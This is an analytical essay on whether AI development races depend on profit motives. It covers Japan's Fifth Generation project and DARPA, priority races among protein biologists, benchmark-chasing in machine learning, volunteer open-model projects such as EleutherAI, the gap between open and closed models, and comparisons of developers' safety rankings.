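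Much of the worry in Congress came from *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They warned that the United States, already losing ground in steel and cars, could soon lose computing too. Birss describes the book as "a call to arms" in a 1984 newspaper review, *Computers that think in Japanese?*. Many American computer scientists thought Feigenbaum was exaggerating. He also wasn't a neutral witness, because DARPA had funded his research for years, and when he testified to a House committee, he recommended DARPA as one of the institutions that could answer the Japanese challenge.

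Congress took the threat seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to it. "Look what they have done to us in the automotive industry," he said. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended that DARPA spend substantially more. President Reagan signed the funding into law that December.

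So Kahn would have asked for the money without Japan, but he might not have got as much. A change in spending because of a rival is the second sign of racing, and here it came from the people who controlled the budget rather than those who understood the technology. In the race model, a developer with a long lead has little reason to hurry. Congress didn't know how long America's lead was, and the officials who thought it was long had good reason not to say so.

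DARPA's engineers may have been watching Japan more closely than Cooper's remarks suggest. In his draft of May 1983, Kahn promised logic machines that would make 100 million inferences a second by 1990, the same speed as the bottom of ICOT's target range. The match could be a coincidence, since both groups were estimating what the same kind of technology could do.

### What the money bought

ICOT built its parallel machines, with about 1,000 processors in total, which it considered the most powerful in the world for this sort of reasoning. One of its programs proved some open problems in algebra. Another compared a criminal case with past cases and the penal code to predict possible judgments. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel was impressed that ICOT had used logic as a single framework for designing both the machines and their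 software.

The main software ran only on ICOT's own machines. A committee that MITI convened valued the results as research but concluded that they were too far from what the market needed for companies to sell them within a few years. MITI then spent 1.3 billion yen a year on a two-year follow-on project, in which a much smaller staff rewrote the best programs for ordinary computers and gave them away.

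That work also showed how far ordinary computers had come. According to Uchida, by late 1993 ICOT's language could make 3.7 million inferences a second on one standard processor from the American company DEC. Twenty-seven such processors would have reached ICOT's lower target of 100 million if they could share the work perfectly. Few customers would have paid for special hardware when they could buy ordinary machines that fast. ICOT closed in March 1995.

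*Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, an outside assessment, attributes some of the difficulty to how MITI organised the work. MITI had set stages and milestones for ten years in advance, which suits product development better than basic research. Still, Japanese companies benefited when their staff returned from ICOT with research experience.

DARPA also failed to achieve the machine intelligence it had promised, after spending its $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on one of IBM's most important computers, warned in 1984 that DARPA risked "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that weren't ready to be solved. A law to reduce the federal deficit disrupted the programme from 1985. DARPA eventually dropped the weakest parts and continued the rest as research on very fast computers.

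The European programmes supported a lot of research but didn't restore European companies' position. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the Japanese companies that had lent staff to ICOT, bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

In *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), the historian Colin Garvey calls the episode an AI arms race that lasted more than a decade. In most arms races, though, each side keeps responding to the other. There is good evidence that other governments responded to Japan, but little evidence that Japan responded in turn. MITI let ICOT's yearly budget fall from 7.2 billion yen in 1991 to 1.3 billion in 1993, while DARPA was still funding faster computers. Japan was similar in this way to DeepSeek, which in 2024 started a price war among Chinese developers that it apparently hadn't meant to join.

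### Robot tanks and missile defence

Foreign governments feared the Fifth Generation project as a commercial threat, and hardly anyone thought the machines themselves would be dangerous. Strategic Computing, however, was a military programme. DARPA wanted to use it to demonstrate a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

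Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group founded by people in the field, called these "killer robots". Its members expected the driverless vehicle to become a robot tank, and asked how it would recognise friendly troops or children in its path. They feared even more that AI would end up controlling nuclear weapons. Reagan had announced his "Star Wars" missile defence plan in March 1983, and they doubted that anyone could write such complex software without errors. Jon Jacky, whose articles from the time are collected in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, explained the software problem in The Atlantic in 1985.

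DARPA knew about some of these concerns. It wrote in its official plan that commanders were worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules for using force can change quickly. It also expected missile defence to depend almost completely on automated systems, because people could not react fast enough.

The critics objected mainly to what DARPA was trying to build, though, rather than to a lack of safety testing. There is no good evidence that DARPA dropped safety tests to keep up with Japan, and it's hard to say how much testing a robot tank should have had when nobody was close to building a useful one. The case shows that governments raced on spending, but it is very weak evidence of whether they would also cut back on safety to compete.

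### Whose profits were at stake?

The owners of Japanese computer companies could expect to gain from the Fifth Generation project, but the officials who ran it could not keep any of the returns. Garvey's *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* describes the project as the first large national AI project to be free from both military influence and corporate profit motives. This is a fair description of how ICOT worked, since it planned no commercial products, worked openly with foreign researchers and ended up giving its software away.

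A race between states is a less convincing explanation of why Japan paid for the project. MITI's job was to help Japanese industry. The project's researchers came from computer companies and went back to them, and when MITI's committee judged the results, it asked whether companies could sell them. Alvey and ESPRIT also existed largely to help companies compete, and companies paid part of the cost.

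Strategic Computing is the most useful of these cases here. DARPA had no products to sell, and Congress paid for everything. Yet Battista worried that American companies would lose their markets, and Kahn planned to spend most of the money in industry. Military rivalry mattered too, since Cooper was helping to plan Reagan's defence build-up and wanted computers useful in a war with the Soviet Union.

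The version of the anti-capitalist account based on owners' motives is hard to apply here, because neither Battista nor MITI's officials had to please shareholders. It could still be right if company owners had pushed their governments to spend, but that doesn't fit DARPA's case well. When Cooper and Kahn toured the country to promote their programme, the researchers were enthusiastic but the companies they met were mostly indifferent.

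The market-pressure version fits the case better. Governments that depend on exports have a reason to react when another country threatens an important industry, even if no official profits from it. But the multipolar trap also predicts this reaction, even between states that don't trade with each other. The United States had both a trade rival and a military one, and Kahn cited whichever was more likely to get him funding.

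## Do researchers race for credit when no profit is at stake?

Scientists often hurry to publish before a rival even when nobody stands to profit from the result. The best evidence comes from biologists who work out the shapes of proteins. But their haste mostly leads to worse research, which is a different problem from unsafe AI.

### Credit for coming first

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton described the priority rule in science, under which credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. Scientists need credit to win grants, promotions and prizes, so they can have a strong reason to rush even when they have no owners to please and nothing to sell.

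Charles Darwin had worked on evolution for about twenty years when Alfred Wallace sent him a manuscript in 1858 with much the same idea. Darwin was distraught. Although he lived on family money and had little financial need to hurry, he put aside the long book he was writing and published a shorter one, *On the Origin of Species*, the next year. He also disliked the custom of naming a species after whoever described it first, because he thought it encouraged "hasty and careless work", as the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein recount in *Race to the Bottom* (2025).

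Scientists who come second lose some of the credit, but not all of it. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the same economists found that teams beaten by a rival were less likely to publish in top journals and were cited 21% less often in later papers. A scientist who cared only about citations would therefore have an enmity of about 0.2 in the race model.

### How Hill and Stein measured a race

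A protein is a long chain of small molecules folded into a shape that affects which drugs will bind to it, so drug designers want to know that shape. To find it, biologists traditionally grew a crystal of the protein, fired X-rays at it and built a three-dimensional model that fitted the results. They then uploaded the structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures from this archive, each the first one solved for its protein. The archive let them measure things that are hard to observe in most sciences:

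1. **Quality.** They combined three technical scores into one index. The scores reflect how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the biologist had set aside for checking, and how many of the model's angles are physically unlikely.
2. **Speed.** They counted the time from the X-ray experiment to the upload. This leaves out the months or years spent growing the crystal.
3. **Competition.** They counted a race whenever the losing team had already uploaded its own structure by the time the winner's became public.

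They also needed to know how important each protein had looked before anyone solved it. They couldn't use each paper's eventual citations, because those may also depend on the quality of the work or the author's fame. Instead they predicted citations from facts a biologist would know at the start, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from, and how many papers others had already written about it. These predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in how papers ranked by citations, but that is enough to separate promising proteins from obscure ones.

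Hill and Stein then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this ranking with structures at the 10th. About 6% of the less important structures were in a race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the important ones. Biologists finished the important structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the bottom quarter.

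The quality gap shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein accounted for each protein's size, which suggests that it doesn't arise mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. The same lead scientist also tended to produce worse structures on important projects than on obscure ones, so the gap probably isn't just due to careless scientists being drawn to famous proteins.

### Biologists with less reason to be first

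Structural-genomics groups provide the best check on these results. These large, mostly publicly funded teams solve the structures of many different proteins to make later ones easier to solve. Their members get less reward for being first, and they published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If important proteins had lower-quality structures only because they were harder to solve, quality should fall by the same amount in both groups.

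| Important proteins compared with obscure ones | Structural-genomics groups | Other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray experiment to upload | About 2 months longer | About 2.5 months shorter |
| Quality | About 0.3 standard deviations lower | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

The structural-genomics groups spent more time on important proteins than on obscure ones, while the other laboratories spent less. The two did work of similar quality on obscure proteins, but on important ones quality dropped more at the other laboratories, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition. They think the true effect may be larger, because the structural-genomics groups may also care a little about being first.

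The groups differ in other ways. Structural-genomics teams solve simpler proteins on average, and they upload their work about a year sooner because they often don't write a paper. Some of the other laboratories are in industry, so the comparison doesn't separate profit-seekers from everyone else. But most of the scientists in both groups worked for institutions without shareholders, and those with more credit at stake rushed more. The desire for credit can therefore cause a race even when no owners are seeking profit.

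A survey experiment by Hill and Stein gives more direct evidence because it varied only the likelihood of a rival. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results, telling some that another team was very likely to be doing the same work and the rest that this was very unlikely. Biologists told to expect a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the rest.

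The biologists surveyed planned to cut their precautions much less than their time. An index of six precautions, such as repeating the key experiment and reviewing the analysis, fell by only 3.4%. Only about a tenth of the biologists contacted completed the survey, and people may be more careful in a questionnaire than in a laboratory. Researchers in a range of other sciences also planned to work faster when they expected a rival.

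Other biologists eventually fixed most of the poor structures, but they usually had to start again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. They don't conclude that science should be less competitive overall, because competition also makes people work harder.

Structural biologists once had a custom that prevented many of these races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it finish without competing. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. This fits the multipolar trap well, since each laboratory could gain by ignoring the custom even if all of them did better work when everyone followed it.

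The structures in the study date from 2018 or earlier. The race may have changed since July 2021, when biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of structures that AlphaFold, an AI system, had predicted without new experiments (Hill and Stein, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, 2026).

### Chasing the top score

Researchers in machine learning, the field behind modern AI, often compete for the top score on a benchmark, which is a shared test. The best published result is called the state of the art, and researchers who chase it choose and present their work mainly to beat it. A few academic teams build whole models, but most researchers publish a new method and compare it with older ones.

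Suppose a university team invents a way to recognise objects in photographs, and the record on the usual benchmark is 81%. In truth, the new method is no better than an old one. Both average 80% when someone tunes their settings properly, and luck typically moves a score up or down by about one point. The team can still write a successful paper:

1. It runs the old method once with its standard settings, which suit this test badly, and gets 78%. This is a weak baseline.
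2. It runs its own method 20 times with slightly different settings and reports only the best result. The luckiest of 20 runs will be nearly two points above average, so the team gets about 82%. This is selective tuning.
3. It announces a new state of the art, one point above the record and four points above the old method.

Half of the four-point gain comes from neglecting the old method and half from luck. The old method would probably reach 82% too if given the same 20 attempts. Every number in the paper is real, and the researchers may sincerely believe they have made progress.

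Critics were describing these habits by 2018. In *Winner's Curse?*, Sculley and three colleagues at Google pointed to cases in which carefully tuned older methods matched or beat newer ones. Lipton and Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that researchers credited new designs with gains that came from tuning.

Four years later, in *Emerging Trends: SOTA-Chasing*, Church and Kordoni blamed the pursuit of top scores on weak leadership and poor reviewing. A busy reviewer can compare two scores much faster than judge an idea. Church and Kordoni also worried that exaggerated claims would lead to another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, but that hasn't happened.

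Companies have since done much the same on public leaderboards. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. They found that the site let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The website's operators disputed parts of the analysis. A high rank also helps a company sell its model, so this case is weaker evidence about credit than the protein study.

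Shared tests are useful because they make progress quick to check. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, while the next best team's was about 26%. Many researchers had doubted that neural networks would work so well, but a gap that large on a test everyone accepted was hard to dismiss.

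Years of chasing scores on ImageNet also produced real improvement. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new set of test photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Every model scored lower on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had led on the old photographs generally led on the new ones too.

The Toronto team also shows why racing without a profit motive is hard to isolate in AI research. Its three members, including OpenAI's future research head Ilya Sutskever, sold their small company to Google within months of winning. A student who chases a top score may want recognition, a well-paid job in industry, or both. Protein research has some of this problem too, since drug companies hire biologists.

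### Bad papers and dangerous AI

The invented paper would waste the time of anyone who built on it, but it wouldn't make AI more dangerous, because its method is no better than the old one and so doesn't bring AGI closer. A real improvement could add to the danger even if the researchers had checked their results carefully.

Poor research can still harm the public. According to a standard that Hill and Stein cite, designing a drug around a protein's shape requires a fairly detailed structure. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories in their study weren't detailed enough. On average, 3.1 years passed before someone improved a structure, so a rushed one could delay a useful medicine.

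An AI developer that skips safety tests could do more immediate harm than a biologist who cuts checks. The protein study makes it plausible that developers would skip tests for credit, but it doesn't measure whether they do. Repeating an experiment protects a scientist's own reputation, whereas many of the people a safety test protects are strangers. Developers seeking credit might therefore cut safety tests more readily than the biologists cut their checks, unless a public accident would ruin the developers' reputation.

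### Prestige inside companies

AI companies now compete for scientific credit as well. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Thousands of AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고* (홍, 2026).

A dispute over priority followed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had published related results just before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the problem after hearing about their work and copied an approach they had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their approach. If Buckmaster is right about the timing, OpenAI changed its plans because of a rival, which is the second sign of racing.

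Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving a problem is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. They complained that companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, identified the new ideas or cited earlier work. Hill and Stein found a similar pattern in biology, where competition led to faster and poorer work on the most important projects.

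The medallists worried mainly about mathematics and other intellectual work, and didn't argue that a hasty proof would endanger the public. One of them, Terence Tao, has made the broader criticism that companies were increasingly focused on "the race to develop extremely powerful, autonomous AI technologies" whatever their value to society, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

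Credit is hard to separate from profit here. OpenAI can't sell a proof about fluids to many people, but a famous result advertises its models to customers and investors. The AI industry has also spent heavily on proving theorems because it sees this as a key to more general reasoning, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. OpenAI's mathematicians may want the credit for themselves too.

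More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind expects its objections to become less convincing over time because ideas about what counts as understanding have changed before (Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, 2026). Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis. But he argued in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that many mathematicians, including himself, care most about solving problems and see understanding as a way to solve them.

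The computational biologist Lior Pachter thought the medallists were right about the companies but too kind to mathematicians. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), he argued that mathematicians haven't put understanding first either, because they have often failed to look after their students and ideas. He also noted that the signatories criticised companies for rushing but said they had themselves been in too much of a hurry to consult more widely.

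## Do volunteer, academic and open-weight projects race?

Volunteers and academics have rarely raced to build AI models. Their best-known models are mostly copies of something a company had already built, so they had no chance of being first. But giving these copies away can affect the race between companies, because it makes catching up cheaper and leading less profitable.

### A student keeps his copy of GPT-2 private

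In 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to rebuild the full version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still holding it back. He spent about 200 hours on it, using free computing time from Google. He announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy 2019) that he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

OpenAI's staff spent an hour explaining how people might misuse the model, but Leahy still meant to release it. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, then used a different argument to persuade him to keep it private. Shlegeris didn't think GPT-2 would do much harm, but he expected someone to build a really dangerous model one day and wanted its developers to feel free to take their time. He argued that if people published copies whenever a developer asked for a delay, developers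 would stop asking.

Leahy gave up less than it first seemed, because his copy of GPT-2 turned out to be poor. In *Addendum*, he reported that it scored 109 on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, while the original scored 8.6. The score is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. He thought he could easily fix the faults and was tempted to, but did not.

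That August two students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 that was nearly as good as the original. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that withholding a model works only if it is hard to copy. Days earlier, OpenAI had noted that several organisations could train a model of that size but that none had released one. It published the full GPT-2 in November, partly because similar models had become common.

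Leahy's restraint therefore kept OpenAI's delay effective for only a couple of months, as one would expect in a multipolar trap. Neither he nor the Brown students had anything to sell, but Google had a commercial reason to give both projects computing time, because the projects showed that its chips could train large models.

### Volunteers rebuild GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, but didn't publish its weights. In July Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started a group on the chat service Discord, soon named EleutherAI, to build a version that anyone could use. Most of the early members were programmers and hobbyists, not academic researchers.

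EleutherAI began with free computing time from Google and released GPT-Neo, in versions with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, on 21 March 2021. GPT-J, with 6 billion, followed in June. For anything larger, the group relied on CoreWeave, a cloud computing company that had agreed in January 2021 to lend it chips without charge. In return, EleutherAI would publish the weights and thank CoreWeave "very loudly". According to EleutherAI's history of its first year, Stella Biderman, one of the group's leaders, told members that CoreWeave was also excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". Microsoft had an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology.

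Commercial rivalry helped to pay for EleutherAI's models, but its members didn't seem to be in a hurry. They finished training GPT-Neo, then forgot about it for several months because they thought of it as practice for something bigger. A worldwide chip shortage held up the next model, GPT-NeoX-20B, until late 2021. They had planned to release it by the end of the year, but it was still improving, so they kept training it until late January. It came out on 9 February 2022 with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

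They did rush to finish the paper in the last week, which EleutherAI calls "a mad dash", but they were trying to meet a date they had announced themselves.

EleutherAI's members were proud of their records. In a statement to the US Senate, Biderman said that three of their models had each been the world's largest open-source language model when released. There is no good evidence that EleutherAI changed a model's size or release date because another open project was close, although such pride could lead to a race.

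### Would withholding the models have helped?

EleutherAI published its reasons for releasing its models while it was still working towards one as large as GPT-3:

1. Safety researchers outside the big companies need a model's weights to study how it works, and they should start before models become truly dangerous.
2. OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, because the paper showed that simply making a known design bigger would work. Anyone with enough money could then do the same.
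3. Propagandists already have cheaper tools, such as troll farms, so withholding language models would do little to protect public debate.

The group also said it would not release a model vastly larger than any before it, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) accepted that releasing the model might speed up research into more capable AI. They expected the effect to be small because the developers pushing hardest already had better models. They also warned that this argument depended on the circumstances and might not justify other releases.

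The second reason is the familiar argument that holding back is pointless because others will go ahead. Leahy told VentureBeat that such models would become a commodity "whether we release a model or not". He was probably right, since Black and colleagues counted twelve larger models of the same general type by early 2022, although nearly all were private. But in 2019 he had accepted that waiting can be worthwhile even when others could go ahead, because it helps establish a habit of caution. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for AI safety work, recalled turning down Leahy's application because EleutherAI's work seemed to be mostly about making AI more capable.

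### Why EleutherAI stopped building bigger models

After GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI nearly fell apart. Leahy and Black left to found Conjecture, an AI alignment company, and others went to OpenAI or to Stability AI, a London start-up. Biderman concluded that it was very hard to keep people working for free while teaching them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

By the end of 2022 other developers had released several larger models, and GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth largest among those that anyone could download. In early 2023 EleutherAI reorganised as a nonprofit research institute. It said that it had trained large models only because researchers needed access to them, and that others now provided it. It turned to studying how models learn, using a set of smaller models called Pythia. EleutherAI now has 15 full-time and part-time staff, and its work includes safeguards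 for open-weight models.

The explanation fits how EleutherAI had behaved before, although a group that had lost its best people might say it was happy to stop even if it wasn't. EleutherAI's enmity in the race model would be close to zero, because it wanted researchers to have a large model they could download, and another developer's model would do just as well.

### How long each copy took

BigScience, which Hugging Face helped organise, brought together more than 1,000 researchers to build BLOOM. France provided computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters, just one billion more than GPT-3. The size suggests that its builders wanted to match OpenAI, but they also spread its training over 46 languages, which made it harder to beat GPT-3 in English. They had a fixed amount of computing time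 and didn't build a larger successor.

LAION, a German nonprofit run largely by volunteers, reproduced a dataset rather than a model. In January 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, but not the 400 million examples used to train it. LAION released a dataset of the same size that August, and one with nearly 6 billion examples the next March. Academics in Munich and the start-up Runway used LAION's data to develop Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI, a for-profit company that benefited greatly from LAION's work, supplied the chips and raised $101 million from investors two months after Stable Diffusion's release.

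Hugging Face started Open-R1 in January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1. Anyone could already download R1's weights, so the project tried to reproduce what DeepSeek had kept private, mainly the training data and code. Hugging Face responded quickly, but it makes its money from a platform for sharing models, so it had little reason to mind that DeepSeek had released its model first.

| Original | Open copy | Time between them | How close the copy came |
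|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | OpenGPT-2 (August 2019) | 6 months | The same size and slightly worse |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-J (June 2021) | 12 months | As good as a small version of GPT-3, but far below the full one |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-NeoX-20B (February 2022) | 20 months | About a ninth of the size |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | BLOOM (July 2022) | 25 months | Slightly larger, but generally weaker in English |
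| DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model (April 2022) | Stable Diffusion (August 2022) | 4 months | Similar abilities from a different design |
| DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) | Open-R1's 7-billion-parameter model (May 2025) | 4 months | As good as DeepSeek's own small version, but far below the full R1 |

Reproducing GPT-3 at full size took more than two years, even with a state supercomputer. Getting chips seems to have been a bigger obstacle than OpenAI's secrecy. EleutherAI waited most of 2021 for hardware, while having OpenAI's code would probably have saved it only a couple of months.

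The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, builds its own models instead of copying a particular one. It publishes the weights, training data and code for its OLMo models. In March 2025 it reported that OLMo 2 had beaten GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released eight months earlier.

Ai2's activities in 2026 do not look like an attempt to reach the frontier. In October it described its mission as building AI that anyone can study and extend, and developing tools for scientists (Ai2, 2026). Google is giving it about $5 million, plus cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026). The $5 million is about 1% of what the largest training run of 2026 probably cost. On 30 November Ai2 began a week of open releases, including training tools and research agents.

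### Companies that give their models away

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from companies, which have business reasons for releasing them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that Meta could give away its Llama models because its business didn't depend on selling access to them. He also wanted to keep Meta from depending on a competitor's AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a popular free model can bring it customers.

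Moonshot first sells access to its models, then also gives them away. It began charging for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Until then, anyone who wanted the model had to pay Moonshot. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected the release to make the model the top open-weight model in the world, which is valuable publicity for a start-up.

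A company can stop giving models away when that no longer suits it. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 without releasing the weights. Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed while giving away many smaller ones. This makes sense if the free models are meant to attract customers to the paid one.

### Three months behind

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the gap like this:

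1. He took scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337.
2. He looked for the first closed model available to the public that had scored at least as high. This was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September.
3. He counted the days from then to 3 December, which came to 93.

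The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind and DeepSeek's R1 was 130, so the gap hasn't shrunk steadily.

Other methods give larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be a better guide. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

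All of these estimates compare companies with other companies. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, 150 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B, and no volunteer group has the chips to train a model that large.

### Cheaper to catch up, less to win

Open release can save later developers a lot of work. In July 2021 OpenAI published some image models that it thought safe to release because they could draw only the kinds of objects in the ImageNet contest. Six days later Katherine Crowson of EleutherAI combined them with CLIP to make pictures from almost any description. EleutherAI estimates that such methods saved at least tens of thousands of hours of chip time compared with training a model like OpenAI's DALL-E.

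The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped devise the race model, warned in 2017 that openness could tighten competition just as developers were about to build very advanced AI. A developer that paused for safety work might then lose the race. If the lead in the model is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.4, halving the lead raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

However, open release also reduces what a leader can earn by being first. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on a model that earns $1 billion a month until a free one matches it. The company earns $12 billion if its lead lasts a year, but only $3 billion if it lasts three months. That is less than it spent, so its investors might not pay for the next model. Moonshot already charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored only slightly higher on one widely used index.

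Supporters of open models, including EleutherAI and Zuckerberg, also argue that open models keep a few companies from controlling AI. If they are right, developers have less to fear from a rival's success, and enmity should fall. In the race model, halving both the lead and the enmity would leave the leader's safety unchanged, so open release makes a race safer only if it reduces enmity proportionally more than it reduces the lead.

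There is little sign so far that open models have calmed the leading companies. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that the model's release in July 2026 caused anxiety in Silicon Valley. A company that expects to lose its advantage in three months can respond by releasing its next model sooner. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, observes that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open ones in "a state of perpetual catch-up". As long as that continues, companies will still benefit from being first. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If their developers can't earn enough to keep up, the leaders' advantage could grow again.

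Open models also do little to reduce enmity that isn't about money. OpenAI's founders wanted to beat DeepMind because they feared what Hassabis might do with AGI. The promise of a free copy three months later would not have reassured them if they thought he could take control in the meantime.

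## Are non-commercial developers more careful about safety?

The public record does not show that non-commercial developers are more careful about safety. American companies have published the most detailed safety policies and test results, and DeepSeek scored badly even before it had outside investors. However, the main safety rankings leave out almost every nonprofit, university and state laboratory, and most of these build models too weak to need the same precautions.

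Outsiders can check five things about a developer: its safety policy, its pre-release tests for dangerous abilities, its use of outside testers, its reporting of incidents, and any decision to delay or withhold a model. Most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, so a laboratory that took precautions but kept them secret would look careless.

### Three rankings

The broadest ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using company documents, news reports, benchmarks and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, from the harms its models already cause to its plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The Institute averaged the grades into a score where 4 is an A and 0 is an F.

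The nonprofit SaferAI scores only safety frameworks, in which developers explain which dangers they will look for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) rated twelve of these on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer gets less credit for writing that it "may consider" a precaution than for promising to take it.

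*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information about their main models. Some concern safety tests and incidents, but others concern things like the water used in training, so a high score means openness and not necessarily safety. The companies fell into a top group averaging 78 points, a middle group averaging 36 and a bottom group averaging 15.

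| Developer | Who owned it at the time | Future of Life Institute, 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | Investors and a nonprofit | 2.28 (C) | 33% | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | Google's shareholders | 2.01 (C) | 20% | Middle group |
| Meta | Shareholders | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | Middle group |
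| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Shareholders, including city governments | 0.88 (D-) | No framework | Not scored |
| Alibaba | Shareholders | 0.87 (D-) | No framework | Middle group |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | Investors | 0.65 (F) | 16% | Bottom group |
| DeepSeek | Its founder | 0.47 (F) | No framework | Middle group |
| Mistral, a French company | Investors | 0.33 (F) | No framework | Bottom group |
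| G42, Abu Dhabi | State-linked and private investors | Not scored | 24% | Not scored |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | The government | Not scored | No framework | Not scored |

DeepSeek's score is the most useful one here. The Institute stopped collecting evidence in the month that DeepSeek closed its first funding round, so the score describes a developer that Liang Wenfeng and his hedge fund had funded. DeepSeek scored about half as much as Alibaba and Zhipu, which work under the same Chinese laws but have shareholders. It had published no safety framework or whistleblower protection policy, and it didn't answer the survey.

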